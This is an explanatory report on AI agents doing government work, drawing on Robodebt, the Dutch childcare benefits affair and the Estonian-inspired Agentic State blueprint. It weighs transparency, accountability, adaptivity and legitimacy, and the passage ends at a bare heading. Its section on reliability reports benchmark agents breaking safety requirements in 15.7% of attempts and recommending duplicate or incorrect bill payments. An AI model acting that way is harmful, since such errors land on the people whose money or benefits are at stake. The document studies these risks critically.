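# Institutions Run Partly by AI Agents: Transparency, Adaptivity and Legitimacy

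## What it means for AI agents to do part of an institution's work

An AI agent is an AI system that receives a goal and uses software tools to carry out several steps towards it, without a person directing each one. Governments and other organisations have begun to give agents work that clerks, analysts and officials used to do, such as handling applications, comparing bids for public contracts, drafting regulations and summarising what citizens want. Some of these projects are only announcements, some are pilots, and fewer have measured results. The main questions they raise are older than AI: how the people a decision affects can find out how an office reached it, how the office notices its mistakes, who answers for them, and why anybody should accept the outcome.

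### One application, six tasks

A cleaner with two part-time jobs applies for housing benefit. The office takes in her form, payslips and lease (intake) and compares them with tax authority records and the population register (checking). Somebody then works out which weeks count towards her income, whether her adult son belongs to the household, and what the limit is under the law (applying the rule). Somebody with the authority grants or refuses the benefit (deciding), and the office sends her a letter with the amount, the reasons and the deadline for objecting (notifying). If she thinks the office miscounted her wages, she can ask another official, and after that a court, to review the decision (appeal).

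Nobody in this chain knows all of it. Parliament set the income limit without having heard of her, her employers report wages without knowing about the claim, and the court sees only disputed files. An institution is a lasting set of rules, roles and procedures through which people settle who does what and who may decide. Viewed as a coordination system, it gathers information, divides tasks, and makes and corrects decisions among many parties. That view narrows the question about AI to which of the six tasks an agent could take and what happens to the others when it does.

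### What counts as an agent

Definitions of the term multiplied quickly. In February 2026, *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy democracies, identified the features they cite most often. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* sets out the resulting description of AI agents as systems that "perceive and act on their environment with a degree of autonomy", use tools as needed to reach specific goals, and adapt when inputs or circumstances change. The OECD reserves "agentic AI" for systems of several coordinated agents that split up a complex task and work on it for long periods with little human supervision. In the benefits office, a single agent might read payslips, whereas an agentic AI system might have one agent read them, another check the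 registers and a third draft the letter.

A fixed program follows steps that a programmer wrote beforehand, such as refusing a claim if income exceeds the limit. A chatbot answers a question, and a person does whatever comes next. An agent with the goal of establishing the cleaner's income for the last three months could open the payslips, find that March is missing, query the tax register, write to the employer and record a total, choosing the order as it went. The OECD's *Governing with agentic AI*, by a working group of government officials, similarly describes a person setting the goal and the boundaries and leaving the individual steps to the system. The word "agent" covers a wide range of systems. *Agentic profiles for effective AI governance* (2026), a paper in *Nature*, proposes describing each one by its autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, which is more informative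 than debating whether a given product counts as an agent.

Several of the six tasks look suitable for agents. The Inter-American Development Bank's *From AI Assistants to AI Agents* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent for renewing business licences that fetches registry data, goes through inspection records, spots inconsistencies and passes on only the cases that need human judgment. In housing benefit, a similar agent could handle intake, checking and much of the notifying, and could apply the rule where that takes only arithmetic. Deciding and hearing appeals are harder to delegate, since the law usually names who may do them.

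How much the office hands over also depends on how far the agent may act without an official. An agent that advises might calculate the cleaner's income and leave the decision to the official. An agent that acts under approval prepares the whole decision, which takes effect when an official signs it. When an agent acts alone, its decision takes effect at once, and a person looks at the file only after a complaint or in a spot check. All three are forms of delegation, which means giving a person or system a task to carry out within limits while whoever set the limits keeps the authority. Human review is a step in which a person checks, approves or can overturn what an automated system has produced. The formal difference between acting under approval and acting alone may matter little in practice if one official has two hundred files to sign before five o'clock and too little time to check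 them.

### How judgment moved from the counter into the software

Earlier computer systems also changed who makes decisions in institutions. In the Netherlands, officials at the State Student Grants Department once decided case by case which students were gifted and poor enough for a grant, and how large it should be. They knew many of the students and sometimes phoned them. They also awarded a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and a head of department who saw a student arrive by car concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, use this office to trace how computers changed who exercises discretion, the room for judgment that a law leaves open. They take the term "street-level bureaucrat" from the political scientist Michael Lipsky, who used it for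 public employees who deal directly with citizens and have considerable discretion.

The ministry brought in computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print decisions. But automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, which left officials less room for judgment. By the early 1980s they still formally assessed each application, but in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer's proposed decision. A new law in 1986 specified the assessment in detail, and staff who processed forms replaced the officials. A person now assessed an application only if the student objected. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. From about 1996 the agency moved towards a third type, the system-level bureaucracy. In this type, applicants enter their own data and computers handle routine cases from beginning to end. The remaining staff design systems, manage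 the process or deal with questions and objections.

Bovens and Zouridis see gains as well as losses in this. The software cannot look out of the window to see who has come by car, but they cite research in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly where expert systems supported them fully. The same research found most errors where the support was partial, because officials then relied on it too heavily. They worry that designers who turn a statute into decision trees have to define its vague terms, and so make policy. An administrative court rejected the interpretation of the travel-expense rules that designers had built into the student-grant system. Bovens and Zouridis also worry about rigidity. Before the Netherlands automated its traffic fines in 1990, a driver who could prove that a road sign had been missing might get the fine reduced. Afterwards the law no longer allowed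 this, and the collection agency had no means of doing it.

AI agents fit this account only in part. Bovens and Zouridis observe that laws with an if/then structure convert easily into software, whereas laws that list interests for an official to weigh do not. An agent that runs on a language model can do some of the work that fixed programs left to people. For example, it can take a letter explaining why someone's income collapsed in March and produce an assessment of "hardship". Discretion then returns to the individual case, but no person exercises it, because the reading of "hardship" in each file comes from the model rather than from an official who has met the applicant or a designer who wrote the criterion down.

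### Who answers, and why anyone should accept the result

In a widely used 2007 definition, Bovens describes accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question it and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The forum for a benefits office might be a court, an audit office or a parliamentary committee. An AI agent can produce an explanation on request, and a forum can judge it, but nobody can dismiss, fine or vote out software. Someone else therefore has to be the accountable actor, and the candidates (the minister, the agency head, the official who signed, the designer, the supplier) each have some reason to blame the others. Democratic oversight, the wider supervision of an institution by elected bodies, courts, auditors, the press and citizens, depends on one of those candidates being the right one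 to hold to account.

An institution has legitimacy when even the people who lose by its decisions accept them, or should accept them. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two kinds. Input legitimacy rests on citizens' say in decisions, such as the cleaner's vote for the parliament that chose the income limit. Output legitimacy rests on the quality of the results, such as whether the right people get the right sum on time. Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which rests on the fairness and openness of the process in between, including whether the office heard the applicant and gave reasons. Much of the case for agents in government concerns output. The OECD working group, for example, writes that people expect services to be fast, simple and responsive. Schmidt warns that a bad process can discredit both the vote behind a policy and the policy's results, and faster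 service would not obviously fix that.

An institution's perceived legitimacy can be higher or lower than the legitimacy it deserves (its normative legitimacy). A claimant who gets her money within ten minutes may think well of an office that unlawfully refuses her neighbour, and a scrupulous tribunal may be widely disliked. Surveys of trust or satisfaction measure perceived legitimacy, so a high approval rating does not show that people have good grounds for their approval.

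Transparency means that those affected, and those who supervise, can find out what was decided, how and why. Bovens and Zouridis wanted agencies to disclose the interpretation of the law inside an algorithm and how its designers arrived at it, and they proposed that agencies put their decision trees on the internet. This provides considerable transparency for a fixed program, because the published tree determines what happens to each file. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so publishing its instructions does not show what it did with the cleaner's payslips. The office also needs a decision record, a stored account of one decision covering the inputs, the rule applied, the version of the system, the steps taken, the approvals and the reasons. Without one, the cleaner has little contestability, which is the practical ability of an affected person to challenge a decision and get it corrected.

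Adaptivity is an institution's capacity to notice that its rules or methods work badly and to change them in time. The Dutch student-grants agency was slow to adapt. It reorganised after students complained in large numbers, but only about ten years after the 1986 law. Successful appeals are one way an office learns that a rule works badly, so contestability benefits the office as well as the applicant. Institutions may need the capacity to adapt more with AI agents than with earlier software, and the usual oversight procedures are not designed for it. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, interviewed six German officials and found that oversight in their agencies consisted mainly of approvals at set moments, such as a new project or a new kind of data, and generally stopped after approval. Six interviews in one country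 are thin evidence, though the pattern is probably familiar to most people who have worked in a ministry.

### How reliable agents are now

Researchers test agents mostly on software and office work, so the results apply only roughly to a benefits office. METR, a research group in Berkeley, rates tasks by how long a skilled person needs to do them. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it has an even chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can run unattended. Requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon a great deal. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gave horizons of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80% for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025.

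Models have improved quickly since. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026 with longer, more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgment. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An office should therefore expect more from an agent that reconciles payslips than from one that assesses hardship.

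Agents score lower in daily work than on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 update on the company's own researchers, estimates that agents completed 46% of tasks of two to four hours without help in October, up from 23% in March. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the commentator Ramez Naam, uses OpenAI's data to calculate that agents there succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. It puts the equivalent at Google at about nine minutes. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Naam is arguing against fast forecasts and OpenAI is measuring itself, but taken together their figures indicate that agents complete about half of tasks lasting a few hours and 80% of those lasting about a quarter of an hour. Success also varies with the kind of work. OpenAI reports 79% success at monitoring training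 runs and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve its models.

*ShellBench* (2026) is closer to casework. It consists of 100 everyday tasks in workspaces cluttered with outdated information, receipts, emails and phishing attempts. The leading agents failed more than a third of their attempts, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, and 15.7% of all attempts broke at least one safety requirement. In one task, agents recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3% of cases. Each agent attempted every task three times under identical conditions, and even the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, succeeded all three times on fewer than half of the tasks. That last result may be the most awkward for a public authority, since applicants with the same facts have a claim to the same decision.

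A long procedure also multiplies small errors. Suppose an agent handles the cleaner's application in twenty steps and gets each one right 95% of the time. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance that all twenty succeed is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

or about 36%. At 99% per step it rises to 82%, and to bring the whole procedure up to 95% each step would have to succeed about 99.7% of the time. Correction changes the picture faster than most improvements to the model would. If a check after every step catches and repairs nine errors in ten, the 95% agent becomes a 99.5% agent, and about 90% of applications come through without a mistake.

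Both assumptions are doubtful. Errors tend to cluster in practice. If the agent errs mainly on irregular wages or foreign leases, more applications are processed without error than calculated, and the mistakes fall repeatedly on the same kinds of people. A flaw in an agent can also recur in every office that uses it, so it can affect more files than one careless official handles. The value of the checks depends on whether the person doing them finds the errors, and legislators who require human review have tended to assume that this happens.

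### What each case can answer

Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits affair involved older automation, but they show what happens when an institution makes decisions quickly and corrects its mistakes slowly. The Agentic State, a blueprint for redesigning government around agents, can be compared with what Estonia has built. The United Arab Emirates' plan covering half of government raises the question of how an outsider could tell actual progress from a target. Albania gave an AI system the title of minister for public procurement, so it is the clearest test of who is accountable when the named office-holder cannot be held to account.

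In the United States, agencies have turned to AI to write and repeal federal rules, which raises the question of whether any person still holds the reasons behind a rule. Experiments with organisations staffed by AI agents bear on whether agents can divide work and correct one another without an official between them. For AI in citizen deliberation, the issue is input legitimacy, specifically whether people still have a say when a machine summarises what they want. For laws that require a human to review the decision, the issue is whether the signature of the official with two hundred files changes anything.

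## Automated benefit decisions in Australia and the Netherlands

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, applied fixed rules and a simple division to old tax records. The Dutch tax authority used a statistical model to pick childcare benefit claims for checking, and officials decided what happened to the parents. Neither system was an AI agent. In both countries, the harm continued after the institution's own lawyers had described the fault in writing.

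### How averaging produced a debt

Australian social security law measures income by the fortnight. Someone who earns nothing in one fortnight and a good wage in the next is entitled to support in the first, because the payment is meant to help people while they need it. But the tax office had only the income that employers reported, often as a single figure for the whole financial year. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, investigated how the Department of Human Services, the agency that made the payments, turned yearly figures into fortnightly ones. The Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the Commission's overview of the process.

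A computer compared the employer's figure with the income the person had declared while on benefit. If the two differed, the department wrote to the person and asked for an explanation online. If the person did not reply, could not explain the difference, or agreed with the employer's total, the system divided that total evenly over the fortnights in the period the employer had given. It recorded an overpayment for each fortnight in which the resulting income was higher than a recipient may earn before the benefit starts to fall. The department added up the overpayments as a debt and charged a 10% penalty. It then took the money out of current benefits or tax refunds, or sent debt collectors.

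Suppose a woman works for 13 fortnights at A$2,000 each, loses her job, and lawfully claims benefit for the other 13, in which she earns nothing. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year and gives no dates. Averaging produces

A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 per fortnight

for all 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she had no income at all. To see what this does to her benefit, take some simplified rates: A$550 a fortnight, reduced by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150. With an income of A$1,000 she would be due only

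A$550 − 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$150) = A$125

so the system finds that she received A$425 too much in each fortnight on benefit. Over 13 fortnights that makes A$5,525, or A$6,077.50 with the penalty. She owes nothing.

The yearly total in this calculation is correct, but the timing of the income is wrong, and her entitlement depends on the timing. Averaging is reliable for people who earned the same amount every fortnight, which people who move in and out of work seldom do. Human Services had evidence of this before the scheme began. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), the agency's own analysis in 2014 showed that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts that staff calculated by hand. Some of those differences may have been small, but a method that so rarely matches the proper calculation is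 hard to defend as a basis for demanding money.

Officials had occasionally used averaging before Robodebt, mostly with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the person's earnings had been regular, and the practice was not always unlawful. Robodebt applied it by default to anyone who did not supply better information about their earnings.

### The reversed burden of proof

In earlier years, a mismatch with the tax records was only a reason to review a file. Staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. The department had to establish that a debt existed. A compliance officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, used legal powers to get detailed pay records from the employer.

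Robodebt moved that job to the recipient. The department treated the employer's figure as proof unless the recipient could show otherwise, sometimes for work done five years earlier, although its own website had told people to keep their payslips for six months. Some employers had gone out of business, and some recipients were on bad terms with a former boss or did not want the boss to know they had been on welfare. Because the savings depended on keeping employees out of the process, the staff who designed the letters deliberately left out the compliance division's telephone number so that people would have to use the website.

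Many letters never arrived because the department sent them to addresses it had held for years. In the 2015 pilots, about 60% of recipients did not respond, far more than the budget plans had assumed. Human Services therefore had good reason to expect that most debts would be based on averaged earnings, but it went ahead. People who replied could also get averaged debts. The letter asked them to confirm what they had earned, and those who truthfully confirmed the yearly figure were not warned that the system would then spread it over the year. By 27 January 2017, the department had raised debts from averaged earnings against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system, according to the Commission's overview in the Tasmanian Times.

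The debt notices did not explain the calculation. The woman in the example was told only the total the department claimed, A$6,077.50. If the notice had shown an income of A$1,000 in a fortnight when she was out of work, she could have seen the mistake at once. The department also expanded quickly, going in September 2016 from a trial of around 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week, about as many as the files it had previously reviewed in a year.

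### Why nobody stopped it for four years

In late 2014, before the scheme existed, lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that the law required the use of actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not be consistent with it. In February 2015 ministers received a briefing that the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, signed the briefing on 20 February. By 3 March officials had drafted a Cabinet proposal that did not mention averaging, stated that no legislation was necessary, and claimed falsely that the way of assessing income would stay the same. The Commission found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal position had reversed. He rejected the finding.

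Recipients could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and some of them won. On 8 March 2017, for example, a tribunal member held that averaging was unlawful because it did not provide enough evidence of a debt. Human Services did not appeal. It recalculated the debts of the people who had won but continued to average everyone else's income, although the law required officials to have due regard to the tribunal's decisions. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this first level, so other people with the same kind of debt could not find out that someone had already won.

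The ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry in early 2017. According to the Attorney-General's Department summary, Social Services withheld its 2014 legal advice and obtained a new opinion from one of the lawyers who had written it. The new opinion allowed averaging "as a last resort" but cited no statute or case for this. When the ombudsman's office pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 document with an untrue explanation of why it no longer applied. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's report openly describes how the system used averaged tax data to fill the gaps when people did not respond. But the ombudsman decided not to question the method's legality, and ministers and officials later cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

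From December 2016, newspapers were full of reports of plainly wrong debts and of a young man's suicide. Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, made some improvements. From early 2017, one of these required a person to take a manual step before the system calculated a debt by averaging. It did not help much, because the official taking that step worked under the same policy, which still called for averaging. The Commission found that Tudge abused his power by using information about welfare recipients in the media to discourage criticism. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, had raised concerns inside the department in 2016. She wrote to its head in January 2017, but the head did not engage with her concerns.

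In August 2018 an outside law firm advised Social Services in a draft that averaging was not permissible, but nobody asked the firm to finalise the advice. The practice ended only after two recipients went to the Federal Court in 2019. The Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser below the Attorney-General, concluded that September that averaged tax data could not by itself establish a debt. On 19 November the government announced that it would stop raising debts on that basis alone. The Commission thought the scheme should have ended, or changed drastically, at the beginning of 2017.

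### What Australia has paid and what it has not yet enacted

According to the Commission, the government refunded A$746 million to some 381,000 people, an average of a little under A$2,000 each, and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. The Federal Court's figures are slightly higher. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, puts the unlawful debts at no less than A$1.763 billion, against about 433,000 people, and the amount recovered at about A$751 million.

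Refunds did not cover the distress or other losses. A class action settled in November 2020 for about A$112 million. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the recipients' lawyers had never seen. The lawyers could now use these to support a claim of misfeasance in public office, which requires that an official knew an act was unlawful or was recklessly indifferent to whether it was. On 23 June 2026 Beach approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million is compensation. No court has tried the misfeasance claim, although Beach thought it stronger for the years after 2017, when the problems were widely known. Most people who repaid an averaged debt can take A$1,750 without submitting evidence, or apply for an individual assessment and possibly get more. Some relatives of people whose deaths a Robodebt contributed to can also claim.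 The administrators expect to make the last individual payments by the end of July 2028, more than eight years after the scheme stopped.

New legislation has moved more slowly than compensation. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in public services. It said that people affected should have a clear way to seek review, departments should explain in plain language where they use automated decisions, and independent experts should be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. It also proposed a body to monitor and audit such systems. The government held a public consultation from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). In July 2026 it was still promising to develop the framework, according to Pollock's *Govt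 to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (2026).

Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, lost patience and introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. It would require transparency, human oversight and rights of review (The Medical Republic, *No more Robodebt*, 2026). According to an article on Chaney's website (2026), the government is unlikely to support the bill because the Attorney-General's Department is working on its own safeguards. Meanwhile, other legislation has been expanding automation. Santow and Sacher (2026), of the University of Technology Sydney, criticise a disability insurance bill that would permit automated decisions with few safeguards.

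Drafting practice has tightened a little. OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), from the office that drafts federal bills, tells departments that a system that itself makes a decision under legislation needs express legislative authority. This requirement is useful because it would force someone to raise the subject with lawyers early. It would not alone have made Robodebt lawful, because authority to automate the calculation would not have made it correct. Parliament would also have had to change the fortnightly income test retrospectively, and the Commission doubted that such a change would have passed quietly.

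### The Dutch affair was more than an algorithm

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance, pay part of the childcare costs themselves, and settle up with the tax authority afterwards. From the early 2010s the authority accused thousands of them of fraud or demanded back everything they had received, often tens of thousands of euros. Official inquiries put much of the blame on how the authority and the courts read the law, and on how officials treated parents they suspected. The authority also used a discriminatory algorithm, which press accounts often present as the cause.

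The algorithm was a risk-classification model, in use from 2013, which scored applications for the likelihood of errors. An official checked the applications with the highest scores, but the scores did not set the amount a family had to repay. Amnesty International, in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), objected that the official received no explanation of the score. The Dutch Data Protection Authority reported in July 2020 that the model had used whether an applicant was a Dutch national as a risk indicator, and found this unlawful and discriminatory. It also found violations outside the model. The tax authority had kept records of the second nationality of about 1.4 million people without needing them, and staff had used nationality when they searched for organised fraud. The accusation of discrimination is therefore well founded, though it applies to the staff's searches as well as to the model's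 scores.

That amount followed from the all-or-nothing rule and would have been the same however the tax authority had selected files to check. If a parent could not prove that she had paid her full share of the childcare costs, the authority treated her as entitled to no benefit for that year. A family that had received €10,000 and could not account for €300 of its own contribution might have to return all €10,000. The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, upheld this interpretation of the statute for years. In October 2019 it ruled that the authority could set a benefit in proportion to what parents had actually paid.

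Officials made things worse in ways that neither the model nor the statute required. In 2014 an anti-fraud team suspected a childminding agency in Eindhoven and stopped payments to about 300 families who used it. The team acted on its suspicion of the agency rather than on scores for individual parents, and did not first examine what each family had done. An advisory committee under the former minister Piet Hein Donner later called the treatment of these families institutional bias. In other cases, staff labelled parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, often on weak grounds, and the label excluded them from ordinary payment plans. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote in a memo that the authority had wronged the Eindhoven parents and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and parliament did not see the memo until 2020.

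The parliamentary committee that questioned ministers and officials published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), in December 2020. It concluded that the treatment of parents had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it criticised parliament and the administrative courts as well as the government and the tax authority. Politicians of most parties had demanded tougher enforcement after a 2013 scandal over benefit fraud by Bulgarian gangs. In February 2024 a broader parliamentary inquiry, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to People and the Law"), reached a similar view of all three branches of the state and warned that it could happen again. Neither inquiry treats the model as the main cause, but the model contributed to the harm by directing checks disproportionately at people without Dutch nationality. Under the all-or-nothing rule, even a routine check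 could be financially disastrous.

The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021. It had already promised every recognised victim at least €30,000. Later measures cleared many of the parents' debts and provided payments for their children. Almost 70,000 parents had applied when registration closed at the end of 2023, and by early 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims. Parents with larger losses needed a further assessment, and many were still waiting for one.

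### Software, law and oversight

Some of Robodebt's errors would not have occurred if officials had done the same work by hand. The online system sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, counted earnings twice when it failed to match an employer's name, or broke down. These were ordinary software failures, and haste had a lot to do with them, since the department launched the system before it had properly evaluated the pilots or tested the screens on recipients. Incomes would still have been averaged, as they were in the manual version of the programme that Human Services ran from July 2015. The software mainly added volume, at a cost per letter so low that the department had little reason to ask whether each debt was worth pursuing. In the Dutch case, working by hand would have removed the scores and with them one source of discrimination, but officials would still have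 hunted for suspect agencies and demanded full repayment.

Australia's statute already protected people with irregular earnings, so the software would not have produced the false debts if someone had specified the calculation the law required. In the Netherlands, the rule itself was disproportionate as the authority and the courts interpreted it. A perfectly accurate system would have applied that rule more thoroughly, so the parents needed a different interpretation of the law or a different law.

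Oversight failed at different points in the two countries. Australian tribunal members identified the error in early 2017, but their decisions affected only the individual cases because the department ignored their reasoning and nobody published it. Publication alone would have helped much less in the Netherlands, where the highest court agreed with the tax authority until 2019.

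## The Agentic State blueprint and its use in Estonia

In both Australia and the Netherlands, officials followed a faulty procedure for years. Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of Estonia who now advises Ukraine's first deputy prime minister, sees fixed procedure as a general weakness of the state. He proposes giving AI agents a result to achieve and letting them work out the steps.

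The idea's main text is a white paper of May 2025. In it, Ilves, Kilian and colleagues (2025), in *The Agentic State*, compare the coming change to the invention of the bureaucratic state in the 19th century. Manuel Kilian directs the Global Government Technology Centre in Berlin, which the World Economic Forum helped to launch in 2024. The white paper divides government into ten layers:

| Layer | What agents would do |
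|---|---|
| Service delivery | Put together services for each person, in any language |
| Internal workflows | Process files towards set targets and pass on unusual cases |
| Data | Combine public and private data, subject to consent |
| Crisis response | Spot early signs, run simulations and start the response |
| Compliance and reporting | Check companies' live data against the rules |
| Policy and rulemaking | Test options and keep adjusting the rules |
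| Leadership | Show leaders how services perform and where risks lie |
| Workforce and culture | Help staff with routine tasks and with learning new skills |
| Tech stack | Run on shared components, from digital identity to computing power |
| Public procurement | Run tenders, negotiate, and pay for results |

Ilves and Kilian presented a longer vision paper at the Tallinn Digital Summit on 9 October 2025. According to ComplexDiscovery's *The Agentic State* (2025), a trade press article, this version has more than 20 contributors and twelve layers. Agents do visible work in six of the layers: service design, workflows, rulemaking, compliance, crisis response and procurement. The other six support that work: agent governance; data and privacy; technical infrastructure; cybersecurity; public finance; and people, culture and leadership.

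The white paper's leadership and workforce layers have merged into one, and there are new layers for governance, cybersecurity and finance. Governance was the most obvious gap, because the white paper explicitly left the regulation, safety and ethics of AI for later. *Vision Paper*, one reader's summary of the October text, describes an appeal framework for citizens and a legal framework that links each agent's actions to an authorised official.

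### Service delivery, workflows and rulemaking

People who need something from the state now search through separate portals and forms. Some governments have grouped their services around "life events", such as the birth of a child, so that parents can register the baby and claim leave in one place. Ilves and colleagues think this works for the cases designers foresaw, but not for someone like a single mother who is not a citizen, gives birth outside her home jurisdiction, has no secure housing and needs urgent medical care. Designers could build a package for her too, but the labour makes each package expensive. Even in Estonia, revamping the services for a few major life events cost millions of euros.

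Agents would assemble a service when somebody asks for it. If a storm damaged a man's house, he would report it and an agent would file his insurance claim, apply for relief funds and arrange the inspections. Agents would also contact people unprompted, for example about a training course that might suit them. Citizens would say what they need, while legislators and officials would still set the rules and budgets. The safeguards in this layer are the least developed. Ilves and colleagues worry that richer people will have better agents, and they ask whether governments should offer everyone a basic public agent, but do not commit to the idea.

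Government staff still move many files along by hand. Ordinary software handles scanned letters, free-text notes and rules that call for judgment poorly, so digitisation has often just turned paper forms into PDFs. "The Agentic State" proposes giving an agent a target and letting it organise the work. One agent might have to approve 90% of construction permits within ten days while rigorously enforcing zoning and climate standards. Another might have to decide routine benefit claims with more than 97% accuracy and explain each decision in plain language.

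Civil servants would then supervise the agents, handle exceptions, make the high-value decisions and revise the targets. As safeguards, every decision the agents make would be logged, and the most complex or novel cases would be referred to a person. The white paper leaves some questions open, including how confident an agent must be before it may proceed alone.

The plan for rulemaking is the most radical. Legislatures now debate and adopt a rule, then often leave it unchanged for years while wages, prices and scientific knowledge change. Ilves and colleagues want people to set broad goals and agents to adjust the specific rules and thresholds "with limited or no human intervention". A city might tell its agent to bring particulate pollution below the level that harms health at the lowest total cost, and the agent would negotiate with local companies' agents over how much each company cuts.

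They propose four safeguards for this:

- The system logs the reasoning steps behind every decision.
- A person can contest or override high-risk decisions while the system is running.
- Every agent has a legal link to a responsible person or institution.
- Each service publishes its fairness, error rates and quality over time, as well as at launch.

Each safeguard would be useful, but a log of a language model's reasoning contains the text the model produced, which may omit whatever in the file determined the decision. Boost, a New Zealand digital company, expects agents to run much of government within five years, but its *Five layers, not five rungs* (2026) concedes that no system in production yet audits an agent's decisions to the standard that decisions about citizens deserve.

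### Opening a café

Suppose a woman wants to open a café. She currently has to register a company, report it to the tax authority, ask the municipality whether the premises may serve food, send a kitchen plan to the food safety agency, and apply for an alcohol licence. Each office asks for her name, address and company number. If the lease spells the address differently from the property register, the food agency sends her back to the municipality, which tells her to ask the landlord, though every official may have followed the procedure correctly.

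In the proposed design, she says what she wants to open and where. Her agent retrieves the company data, fills in the applications and tells her what is missing. A government agent checks the documents, reconciles the two spellings of the address and issues the licence at once if everything fits. An official sees the file only if something about it is unusual, such as a dispute over who owns the yard. Under the white paper's target, this kind of agent would issue licences in real time and help cut the time it takes to set up a business by 75%.

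If opening the café now takes, say, 40 days, a 75% cut would reduce that to ten. But if building the kitchen and waiting for an inspection take 20 of those days, an agent that eliminated all the paperwork would only halve the total. Reaching ten days would also require faster building work or a shorter wait for the inspection. Estonians have long been able to register a company online with ordinary software, so their gain from agents would have to come from the messier steps that follow.

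### The argument for managing by outcomes

The people who write a procedure have to guess which cases will arise. When a case does not fit, an official can follow every step and still produce a bad result. The automated Dutch traffic fines had this defect. An AI agent instructed to fine only drivers who could have known the speed limit might have looked at a driver's photograph of the spot where the sign was missing.

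The stronger half of the argument is that managing by outcomes promises much more adaptivity, because failures can be corrected faster. In an office that works by prescribed steps, someone has to notice that the steps are failing, design new ones and often get a law changed, which took about ten years in the case of the Dutch student grants. An office that works towards a result can compare its performance with the target every day. If café owners keep having trouble with one document, the agent can ask for a different one the next day. Ilves and colleagues add that fully logged decisions leave less room for bribery. ComplexDiscovery also reports their warning that private companies will build these services on commercial terms if governments wait.

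Others agree with this diagnosis but not with the proposed remedy. Georgetown Law's *Legitimacy and Accountability in the Information-Era Administrative State* (2026) counts the proliferation of process, paralysis and inaction among the threats to the legitimacy of American agencies, but concludes that the rapid arrival of automated "solutions" has made the system's problems worse. Writing about earlier software, Calo and Citron argued in *The Automated Administrative State* that legislatures delegate power to agencies because agencies respond expertly and nimbly, and that automation gives up both qualities. Agents could plausibly restore the nimbleness. Whether they could restore the expertise is more doubtful, because officials who see only the exceptions may lose their feel for ordinary cases.

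The white paper's figures describe problems in public administration but don't show that agents can solve them. It cites a survey in which 94% of British civil servants reported inefficient processes, but the survey comes from Appian, a company that sells process automation software. Its estimate that compliance costs up to 3.5% of the European Union's economic output dates from 2006. Evidence that agents solve these problems was scarce when Ilves and colleagues wrote. They acknowledge that even the most digitally advanced administrations were only beginning to experiment, and describe themselves as relatively optimistic about reliability. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) still describes the reliability of agents in public bodies as a significant concern. The World Economic Forum, which helped to found Kilian's centre, warns in *Making Agentic AI Work for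 Government* (2026) that governments may invest in the wrong places and launch pilots that never scale.

### What a target leaves out

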